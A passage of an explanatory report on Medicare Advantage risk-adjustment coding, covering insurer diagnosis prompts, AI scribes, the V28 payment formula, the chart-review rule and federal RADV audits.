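Weaver and colleagues counted 568,000 home visits to UnitedHealth members after which nurses diagnosed the disease. These diagnoses were worth nearly $1.4 billion over three years. The Lown Institute, a health research organisation, analysed claims for the news outlet STAT. Its *How one Medicare Advantage insurer made billions from overdiagnosis* reports more than 1.3 million diagnoses of unspecified artery disease at UnitedHealth from 2018 to 2021, worth an estimated $4 billion. The two counts don't conflict, because the second covers an extra year and isn't confined to home visits. Screening with QuantaFlo and similar products rose greatly among MA patients over those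 years, while the rate of diagnosis in traditional Medicare fell.

Like searching low-yield charts, screening people without symptoms yields many false positives because few of those screened have the disease. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 percent have it, and a test detects 80 percent of them but also flags 10 percent of everyone else. For every 100 people screened, the test would produce 8 true positives and 9 false ones, so a nurse who diagnosed everyone with a positive result would be wrong more often than right.

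Some nurses doubted that the device worked even that well. Shelley Manke, who left HouseCalls in 2022, tried it on herself and got varying results. She said that when she and others complained, managers told them the data supported the tests and to keep going. Amy Chappell, a 73-year-old neurologist and keen runner with no symptoms, tested positive at a HouseCalls visit, and UnitedHealth later confirmed that her diagnosis was a mistake. Such errors may have been unintended, but UnitedHealth chose to test people with no symptoms and, if Manke is right, continued after its own nurses objected.

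According to Lawrence (2025), a reporter at STAT, the Department of Justice declined to pursue a case against UnitedHealth over the test, and a law firm that represents whistleblowers is suing the company. Neither the department's decision nor the lawsuit shows whether the diagnoses were correct.

### Prompts that a doctor has to answer

Nicholas Jones, a family doctor in Oregon who worked for UnitedHealth until 2023, described similar prompts at ordinary appointments. The company often gave him a checklist of possible diagnoses before he saw a patient, but only for Medicare Advantage patients. He had to confirm, rule out or defer each diagnosis before the software would let him move on. The checklists were optional at first but later became mandatory.

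Some of the suggestions had little evidence behind them. Jones said the software proposed long-term insulin use for patients who had received insulin once, during a hospital stay long before, and a clotting disorder for patients who regularly took aspirin. Another doctor's list repeated an error from earlier records, a lower-leg amputation for a patient who was not missing a limb. A third doctor received a suggestion of heart failure "based on prevalence of this condition in our patient population", which, as worded, relied on no fact about the individual patient.

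One UnitedHealth practice offered doctors up to $37.50 a year per MA patient if they confirmed or ruled out more than 90 percent of the suggested diagnoses. A doctor with 800 such patients could earn $30,000 a year. The bonus paid the same for either answer, but Tom Lin, another former UnitedHealth doctor in Oregon, said it was easier to confirm a diagnosis, especially if an earlier doctor had already done so. He said he did not have time to rule it out. The bonus may therefore have increased the number of diagnoses without paying for them directly.

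When patients of UnitedHealth's doctors moved from traditional Medicare to the company's plans, their risk scores rose by an average of 55 percent in the first year. The average increase was 30 percent for all people who switched to MA and 7 percent for people who stayed in traditional Medicare. But UnitedHealth's practices also trained doctors to code diagnoses and called patients in to have old diagnoses recorded again, so the 55 percent increase can't be attributed to the checklists alone.

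### What UnitedHealth's audit tested

UnitedHealth defends HouseCalls with an audit it commissioned from FTI Consulting. The consultants reviewed 200 random visits from 2025, which had produced 494 HCCs, according to the Becker's article *UnitedHealth*. Healthcare Dive reports that they found support in the records for 96.6 percent of the HCCs, which leaves about 17 unsupported.

FTI used the government's own audit method, which does not check whether the patient has the disease, according to a company spokesperson in Payer Perspectives' *UHC’s HouseCalls Report Shows Medical Record Support but Ignores Central Question*. The reviewers checked whether the codes matched what the visiting clinician had documented. The audit is decent evidence that HouseCalls codes its nurses' notes accurately, but it can't detect false diagnoses that nurses wrote down because the software suggested them. Detecting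 those would require re-examining a random sample of the patients, with laboratory tests where they exist.

### AI note-writing tools

An ambient AI scribe drafts the visit note, which the doctor edits and signs before anyone codes from it. The draft may include a condition that the doctor discussed and treated but would not have had time to type, and the extra code is then proper. The draft may also turn a passing remark about an old illness into a current diagnosis. If the doctor signs without noticing, the error becomes part of the medical record.

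Vendors increasingly sell these tools as a source of revenue. *Policy brief*, an article on scribes and the "coding arms race", quotes a July 2025 announcement by Ambience Healthcare that its product "drives revenue-cycle performance". The article argues that basic transcription is becoming cheap, so vendors compete on notes that support higher-paying codes and fuller lists of the patient's problems. Another vendor advertises about $13,000 a year in recovered revenue per clinician, according to HLTH (2026).

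Researchers without a product to sell have found much smaller effects. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) compared doctors in one health system who adopted an AI scribe with doctors who didn't. It measured relative value units (RVUs), which Medicare uses to price doctors' services. UCSF, the researchers' university, reports that the study covered 1,565 physicians and nearly 1.2 million outpatient visits between January 2023 and April 2025. The 698 adopters generated 5.8 percent more RVUs, worth about $3,044 a year per doctor, and insurers did not deny more of their claims. The doctors were not randomly assigned a scribe, so those who adopted one may have differed in other ways.

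Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, reports that a study of five health systems found extra revenue of $167 a month per clinician, or about $2,000 a year. The researchers linked it to clinicians seeing more patients, which does not require heavier coding. The vendor's $13,000 is more than four times the UCSF figure and more than six times the figure from the five-system study.

HLTH reports that Trilliant Health, an analytics company, examined outpatient billing from 2018 to 2024 at six large health systems that had publicly adopted scribes, and found that visits shifted towards higher-intensity codes at all six. But scribes were uncommon for most of that period, and Medicare changed its rules for choosing visit codes in 2021, so the shift could have other causes.

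All three results concern billing for visits. A doctor chooses a visit code according to the complexity or length of the appointment, whereas an MA risk score depends on which diagnoses the doctor records. A scribe could raise either without changing the other. If a scribe led each doctor to record one extra HCC a year, which a study of RVUs could easily miss, the MA plan would gain more, at the $3,400 average, than the $3,044 that UCSF reports from visit billing.

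There is also evidence that scribes leave diagnoses out. HCC Buddy's *Ambient AI scribes omit more than they invent* (2026) describes a pilot in which 31 physicians drafted 7,545 notes with a scribe. Reviewers checked 356 of the notes and found that accidental omissions were the most common error, at 18 percent. Omitting a chronic condition can lose a plan an HCC, so an untuned scribe might lower risk scores. But customers are more likely to complain about omissions, which cost them money, than about invented diagnoses, which can bring money in. A vendor that only responded to complaints could make its product overcode without intending to.

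### Whether a model could learn to overcode

A model's estimates could drift in the same direction because of its training data. Suppose 10 percent of patients with a certain mix of drugs and test results have a particular disease, and an insurer prompts doctors about it for 400 such patients. The doctors record the disease in all 40 patients who have it and in a quarter of the 360 who don't, for a total of 130 patients, or 32.5 percent. If the insurer then trains a model on the doctors' answers, the model will estimate a 32.5 percent chance of the disease for the next patient of this kind.

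If the insurer has set the software to prompt whenever the estimate exceeds 20 percent, it will now prompt for every such patient, and nine in ten prompts will be wrong. A model trained on confirmed test results would estimate 10 percent and would not prompt for any of them. The first model leads to overcoding, though no one designed it to, because it learned to predict which diagnoses doctors accept rather than which conditions patients have.

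A model that learns from past submissions also copies their unsupported codes. Training or ranking by revenue adds another bias. A condition worth $5,000 with a 5 percent chance of being real has an expected value of $250, while a $1,000 condition with a 20 percent chance has an expected value of $200. A system that ranks prompts by expected revenue will therefore put the less likely diagnosis first. A model could even learn which wording, or which doctors, produce the most confirmations, which would come closest to software optimizing for a goal that nobody at the firm had chosen.

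No documented MA case described so far shows software learning to overcode. Kaiser's queries to doctors allegedly came from programs that staff had designed to find conditions that would raise payments, and the HouseCalls suggestion came from a fixed rule. The closest example in the reporting is a scoring system for choosing which patients to visit. Three former managers, who had worked for Humana or for both Humana and Signify, said insurers especially valued patients whose earlier home visits had brought extra payments. If some of those earlier diagnoses were false, the scores would lead insurers to send nurses back to renew them. But the scores were used to choose patients, not diagnoses, and nothing in the managers' account suggests that a model had learned the scores from data. The idea that models learn to overcode remains an inference from how they work, though a fairly safe one wherever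 an insurer trains them on accepted codes and never checks those codes against the patients' actual conditions.

### The firm's choices and the clinician's judgement

People made most of the important decisions in these examples. In the hypothetical one, the insurer decided to train the software on doctors' answers and set the threshold for prompting at 20 percent. At UnitedHealth, by Jones's account, someone limited the checklists to MA patients and later made them mandatory. The company could have kept the same software and required a test before a nurse accepted a diagnosis of hyperaldosteronism. On this view, software that proposes diagnoses is only a more effective way for a firm to get what it already wanted.

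That reply doesn't fully address how a suggested diagnosis affects the clinician's thinking. Jones thought the design of the checklists led to good-faith errors, as busy doctors clicked through the boxes. A doctor who would never have thought of a disease now has to find a reason to reject it, which is a different task from working out what is wrong with the patient. The firm may not have intended this change and may not know how large it is.

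Nathanael Lacaria, a nurse practitioner who made home visits for Signify in 2019 and 2020, says he recorded a bereaved woman's answers to a standard depression questionnaire but did not diagnose depression. He says she later called the company to ask why the diagnosis was in her chart. CVS says that Signify's clinicians decide independently which conditions a patient has. But if Lacaria is right, her answers led to a diagnosis that he didn't make. His account doesn't show whether anyone at the company intended this.

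An insurer could quite easily measure the effect of its prompts by switching them off for a random group of clinicians, comparing the two groups' diagnoses, and then testing a sample of the patients who received the extra ones. Avoiding such a test may amount to deliberate ignorance in the legal sense, but it differs from setting out to overcode and calls for a different remedy. A duty to test the prompts would expose errors that nobody has measured, which punishing bad intent would do little to address.

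### The inspector general's guidance on prompts

The health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) addressed AI prompts in its February 2026 *Medicare Advantage Industry Segment-Specific Compliance Program Guidance*, its first compliance guidance for the programme since 1999. In a passage quoted by the law firm Frier Levitt, the inspector general says it may be abusive to query physicians through electronic record systems, "including prompts generated by artificial intelligence algorithms", to add diagnoses "that patients did not have" or that did not affect their care.

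The inspector general mentions artificial intelligence only in a parenthesis, while describing a much older practice. The wording applies equally whether a person or a program produced the prompt. The second ground matters for cases like hyperaldosteronism because it covers a diagnosis that is correct but does not affect treatment. *MA ICPG Part 1*, by Healthicity, a company that sells compliance services, reproduces the list of five suspect practices. Only the description of this practice mentions artificial intelligence, and none of the five deals with how a firm trains its models.

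The guidance is voluntary and creates no new legal duties. Frier Levitt argues that it could still matter under the False Claims Act, because a firm that continues a practice after a public warning will find it harder to deny knowing about the problem.

The inspector general also recommends that plans teach staff and contractors how to use prompts properly and oversee that use, according to RISE's *3 takeaways for Medicare Advantage organizations from OIG’s new compliance guide*. Plans should also compare how often each HCC appears and investigate anomalies. Frier Levitt notes that they can use artificial intelligence to flag clinicians whose coding is unusual. That check would probably miss a bad prompt that every nurse in a company sees, since they would all record the same odd diagnosis at a similar rate. Finding such an error requires a comparison with other insurers or with traditional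 Medicare, where doctors rarely diagnose secondary hyperaldosteronism.

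## What happened when the payment rules changed

If payment drives coding, changing what Medicare pays for should change how plans code, even if insurers keep the same software. Since 2024, CMS has replaced the V24 payment formula with V28, and for 2027 it will stop counting many of the diagnoses that plans add through chart reviews. It is also trying to audit far more plans. V28 roughly halved the measured gap between MA and traditional Medicare, but mostly because codes that plans had already recorded lost their value. The evidence so far doesn't show whether plans stopped recording them.

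### What V28 stopped paying for

CMS has long held that the formula should not pay for diagnoses that leave a lot to the discretion of whoever records them. V28 applied this principle in two ways. It dropped some conditions, including protein-calorie malnutrition and angina, according to Marr, Ryan and Meyers (2026), in *Exposure to the new Medicare Advantage risk adjustment model varies across insurers*. According to Adler and colleagues, it removed about 2,000 diagnosis codes. For some other diseases, such as diabetes and heart failure, CMS levelled the payments, so a plan no longer earns more by recording a more serious form.

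V28 levelled the payment for diabetes, so a plan gets the same amount whether or not the member has complications. *Accuracy of Medicare Advantage risk adjustment at the plan level* (Johnson 2026), a presentation by a MedPAC analyst, gives that amount as 0.166 points of risk score, or $1,753 in 2024. Searching the charts of known diabetics for complications therefore adds nothing in that category, though finding a member whose diabetes nobody has recorded still raises the plan's payment.

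CMS still pays different amounts for some related diagnoses. In Johnson's example, vascular disease with complications adds 0.455 to a patient's risk score, or $4,804, while many codes for simpler vascular disease now add nothing. A plan therefore has less reason than before to look for vascular disease in general, but good reason to look for the complications.

V28 also prices conditions using costs from 2019 instead of 2015, so part of the change in scores has nothing to do with discretion.

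### Half the gap, from the same diagnoses

Johnson (2026), in *Medicare Advantage coding intensity during the first year*, calculated 2024 risk scores under both formulas. MA scores were 18 percent above those of similar people in traditional Medicare under V24 and 9 percent above under V28, a difference of 8.8 percentage points before rounding. Both calculations used the same 2023 diagnoses, produced by the same doctors, coders and software, so the change in formula alone removed about half of the gap.

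This is good evidence that CMS can cut what it pays for a given set of codes without regulating software. Johnson estimates that V28 saved $10 billion in 2024, even though it counted for only a third of that year's payment. But the calculation can't show why plans recorded the codes, because it would have come out the same whether a program had invented every dropped diagnosis or doctors had found them all.

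The cut was largest for the organisations that coded most heavily. Those that coded 20 to 25 percent above traditional Medicare under V24 dropped by an average of 11.5 points, and those at 10 to 15 percent dropped by 5.5. But organisations at 0 to 5 percent dropped by 7.9 points, more than some that coded more heavily. Kaiser may be part of the reason, since it coded only slightly above traditional Medicare in 2021 but was among the insurers most exposed to V28 in Marr and colleagues' study. An insurer can depend heavily on the conditions V28 removed without having high scores overall.

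Marr and colleagues ran a similar calculation on diagnoses from 2021. Average MA scores were 5.8 percent lower under V28. They were 17.9 percent lower at SCAN, a California insurer, about 8 percent lower at UnitedHealthcare, and almost unchanged at Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan.

Much of the difference in coding remained under the new formula. For the ten conditions that contributed most to the gap under V24, Johnson found that codes V28 excludes made up 30 percent of the difference in how often the two programmes recorded them. The other 70 percent came from codes that still count, mainly for diabetes, heart failure, chronic lung disease and morbid obesity. Only 29 codes accounted for 52 percent of the difference. A plan that wanted to replace its lost revenue could start with the few conditions it already recorded unusually often.

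### Whether plans changed what they recorded

If plans recorded malnutrition for the money, they should have recorded it less once it stopped raising their payments, while doctors in traditional Medicare kept recording it as before. Plans should also have put more effort into recording conditions that still raise payments. Testing this takes time because CMS phased in V28 over three years. The table follows a hypothetical condition worth $3,000 under V24 and nothing under V28.

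| Year of diagnosis | Payment year | Weight on V24 | What the diagnosis paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2023 | All | $3,000 |
| 2023 | 2024 | Two-thirds | $2,000 |
| 2024 | 2025 | One-third | $1,000 |
| 2025 | 2026 | None | $0 |

If reviewing a chart cost $34, as assumed earlier, a search for this condition in 2024 would still have paid if it succeeded once in 29 charts, or once in 294 if the cost was $3.40. Plans with cheap software therefore had a reason to keep looking for dropped conditions after plans with only human readers should have stopped. Diagnoses of dropped conditions from 2025 were the first to earn nothing under the main formula, but MedPAC's latest measured scores use diagnoses from 2023.

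Medicare may still pay for some dropped conditions through its separate formula for drug coverage, which also counts diagnoses. MedPAC (2026) reports in a comment letter to CMS that about 82 percent of the diagnoses in the drug formula also counted in the main one between 2019 and 2023. A clean test needs a condition that no longer affects payment under either formula.

MedPAC's lower figures for 2025 and 2026 don't show how plans responded to V28, because they are projections that subtract a fixed 2.9 points a year for it, a third of the 8.8. The CMS officials' estimate that V28 halves the gap has the same limitation, and Adler and colleagues think it probably overstates the effect, because plans and doctors can change what they record.

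The closest thing to evidence on insurers' behaviour is a supplementary analysis by Marr and colleagues, which tracked insurers' payment scores through 2024. Scores fell at SCAN, Kaiser and Cigna, which were among the most exposed to V28, and rose at CVS and Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan, which were less exposed. The researchers suggest that the insurers whose scores fell couldn't adapt immediately. That seems right, but it is a weak result, because with V28 counting for a third of the payment, SCAN's scores would have fallen by about 6 percent even if its coding had not changed. The fall shows only that SCAN did not find enough new diagnoses to make up the loss.

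Insurers' finances also suggest that they did not quickly replace the dropped codes with new ones. Marr and colleagues report that UnitedHealthcare described V28 as a "price reduction" and gave it as one reason for lower earnings. Arnold Ventures cites evidence that plans absorbed more than three-quarters of the lost revenue and left benefits and premiums largely unchanged. MedPAC found that rebates reached a record in 2026 because plans adjusted their bids. Insurers that had quickly replaced the codes would have had much less lost revenue to absorb. UnitedHealth presumably had software as good as anyone's, since it owns Optum. If it could have produced as many paying diagnoses as it liked, V28 should not have reduced its earnings much, though earnings depend on many things besides coding.

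Georgetown CHIR expects plans to catch up with V28. Plans still compete on risk scores under V28, and vendors already sell V28 training, coding manuals and specialised artificial intelligence. These products show that there is demand for help adapting to V28, but not that plans have adapted successfully.

CMS also expects coding to keep growing. Its fact sheet *2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rate Announcement* (2026) forecasts that the underlying trend will raise MA risk scores by 2.5 percent in 2027. For traditional Medicare, CMS assumes growth of about 1.6 percent a year from 2025 to 2027. If the two forecasts are comparable, the gap would widen by roughly 0.9 percent a year, which is within the range of the growth rates before V28. Both figures are forecasts that rest partly on past trends.

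Software could make the adjustment faster. A vendor can redirect a program from a dropped condition to one that pays by changing the table that links codes to payment categories, whereas doctors and coders need retraining. If plans moved to the newly valuable conditions faster after V28 than after the previous large revision in 2014, that would be some evidence that software had sped up the practice. HHS OIG's work plan lists a project under way that may help, *Trends, Patterns, and Key Comparisons Related to CMS-HCC Risk Adjustment*.

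### Chart reviews that name no visit

In January 2026, CMS proposed that diagnoses from unlinked chart reviews, which don't identify the original visit, should no longer count towards risk scores from 2027. According to Georgetown CHIR, CMS estimated that the change would cut payments to MA plans by 1.53 percent, or $7.12 billion.

MedPAC supported the proposal but doubted the savings. Unlinked reviews made up about 42 percent of all chart reviews in the 2023 data. When the commission tried to match them to visits, 80 percent had a record for the same person on the same dates. It therefore expects plans to link most of these reviews and keep the money. It suggested that CMS consider excluding linked reviews too, since traditional Medicare has nothing equivalent. It also repeated its 2016 recommendation to stop counting diagnoses from health risk assessments.

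In its comments on the proposal, AHIP (2026), the insurers' trade group, supported limits on unlinked reviews but objected that the year's changes, combined with low growth in the base rates, would leave plans short of money. Most of the comments CMS received on the exclusion opposed it unless CMS made exceptions. Commenters argued that technical problems sometimes prevent plans from linking a valid diagnosis to a visit, that small and regional plans would suffer most, and that a plan can't access the previous year's visit records for a member who was then with another insurer.

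CMS accepted the last argument. Its final notice, in April 2026, excludes diagnoses that come from unlinked reviews, except for members who were with a different MA company in the previous year. CMS refused to delay the rule or phase it in. It estimates that the rule will lower payments by 1.53 percent, compared with 1.78 percent without the exception. (The proposal's estimate was also 1.53 percent, but the match is a coincidence, because CMS calculated that figure with an updated risk formula it later decided not to adopt.) Even with this cut, CMS expects payments to plans to rise by 2.48 percent in 2027, not counting any growth in coding.

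CMS and MedPAC disagree sharply about how many unlinked reviews belong to a visit. CMS says about 85 percent of the 88.8 million it received for 2023 matched no visit on record, even when it allowed the dates to differ by up to three days. Unlike MedPAC, CMS also required the billing provider to match. If both counts are right, most of these patients saw someone on the date in question, but the review listed a different provider. The mismatch could be a clerical problem or a sign that the diagnosis came from somewhere else. The two analyses may also cover different sets of records.

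The rule's effect depends on which estimate is right. If MedPAC is right, plans can recover most of the money by matching old reviews to visits, and they have until at least the end of January 2028 to submit data for 2027 payments. Matching millions of records requires software, which Wolters Kluwer already sells, so the rule could easily increase the use of chart-review software. If CMS's count is more accurate, plans will lose payment for many of these diagnoses unless they can submit the missing visit records.

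CMS described its aim as "data and program integrity" and said clearly that it wasn't trying to reach any particular level of coding. The rule closes one channel for submitting diagnoses. Whether a diagnosis will count depends on whether the plan links it to a visit, not on whether a language model or a human coder found it. The rule doesn't affect software that prompts a doctor during an appointment or chooses whom to visit at home, because the resulting diagnoses arrive on ordinary visit records.

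The further options in Johnson's September 2026 presentation would also change payments without restricting the software a plan can use. They include removing more discretionary diagnoses and making a larger deduction from the companies that code most heavily. Johnson also considers basing the formula on MA members' own costs and diagnoses, which could make prices more accurate, but notes that plans would still gain by recording more diagnoses.

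### Federal audits

CMS checks submitted diagnoses through Risk Adjustment Data Validation (RADV) audits. It picks a sample of a plan's members and asks for the medical records behind their diagnoses. The plan can send up to two records for each HCC, and one valid record is enough. Because the plan has to produce the support, the government avoids the difficulty that hurt its case against UnitedHealth, where it had to show that no record anywhere supported a code.

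In May 2025, CMS announced that it would greatly speed up these audits. It confirmed most of the plan in January 2026, according to *CMS Doubles Down On RADV Audit Changes*, an article by the law firm Crowell & Moring. CMS intends to start a new round about every three months, covering payment years 2020 to 2024, and to sample 35 to 200 members per contract.

How much the audits recover depends on whether CMS extrapolates, which means applying the error found in the sample to a larger group of members. Suppose a contract has 12,500 members in the group CMS samples from, and an audit of 200 finds an average overpayment of $1,000 per member. With extrapolation, the plan repays about $12.5 million, before any allowance for sampling error. Without it, the plan repays $200,000 and keeps more than 98 percent of the overpayment.

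A 2023 rule set out how CMS would extrapolate from audit samples, but a federal court in Texas struck it down in September 2025. CMS has appealed. As of March 2026, CMS had not decided whether to extrapolate in its audits of 2020 payments or recover only the overpayments found in the sample, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMS Releases PY 2020 RADV Audit Methods And Instructions* (2026).

In November 2026, CMS proposed further changes to the audits. EconoTimes' *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal* (2026) reports that the agency estimates they could bring in about $9 billion for each payment year. That would be far more than the $13.7 million recovered for 2007, but it is the agency's own forecast, and the rule isn't final and is open for comment until 19 January 2027.

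The HHS inspector general audits plans separately. In *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding*, Pifer Parduhn (2026) reports that two of these audits, released in September 2026, found almost $180 million in overpayments over two years to a Humana plan and a UnitedHealthcare plan in Wisconsin. The auditor concluded that records didn't support the codes, which doesn't establish that software added them or that anyone intended the errors.

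### Software that looks for codes to remove

CMS decides whom to audit using two predictive models, which score members across the whole programme by how far their risk scores would probably fall in an audit. For payment years 2018 and 2019, CMS sampled from the top tenth. For 2020 it widened the pool to members in the top quarter on either model, Crowell & Moring reports. The calculation is much like the one behind an insurer's chase list, which ranks charts by the revenue a search might add, except that CMS ranks members by the revenue an audit might remove.

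The government has been slower to use software to read the charts. In January 2026, CMS was still planning to acquire AI to support its coders, and it said certified human coders would make any decision that could lead to a repayment.

CMS's models show that charts don't have to be ranked only by new revenue, but insurers' current chart-review programs still might not be good at deleting codes. CMS's models choose members without judging whether a chart supports a diagnosis, and the articles describing the models give no accuracy figures. Deleting a code is also harder than adding one, since the support for it may be in any of the year's records.

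An invented example shows how much that difficulty should matter. A plan has submitted 10,000 codes, of which 500 are unsupported. Its program flags all 500, but it also misses the support for 5 percent of the others and wrongly flags those 475. Nearly half the flags are wrong, and at $3,400 a code, a plan that deleted every flagged code would give up about $1.6 million that it was entitled to. If a person checks each flag first, at $34 each, the checking costs about $33,000, which is small compared with the $1.7 million the plan loses by deleting the 500 unsupported codes.

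Extrapolation would change that calculation, because a plan that expected to repay the $1.7 million anyway would lose little by deleting the codes early and would reduce its legal risk. If CMS's audit rules take effect and plans then delete many more codes with the programs they already own, the firms' instructions must have been the main obstacle. If plans try to delete more codes and the programs do it poorly, the technology was a bigger part of the problem.

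The audits will take longer to provide evidence about language models. Payment year 2020 is based on diagnoses from 2019. The audits for payment year 2024 will be the first to cover a year when large language models were widely available, and CMS would begin them in early 2027 if it keeps to its schedule. Even then, the findings usually won't show whether a person or a program proposed a code.
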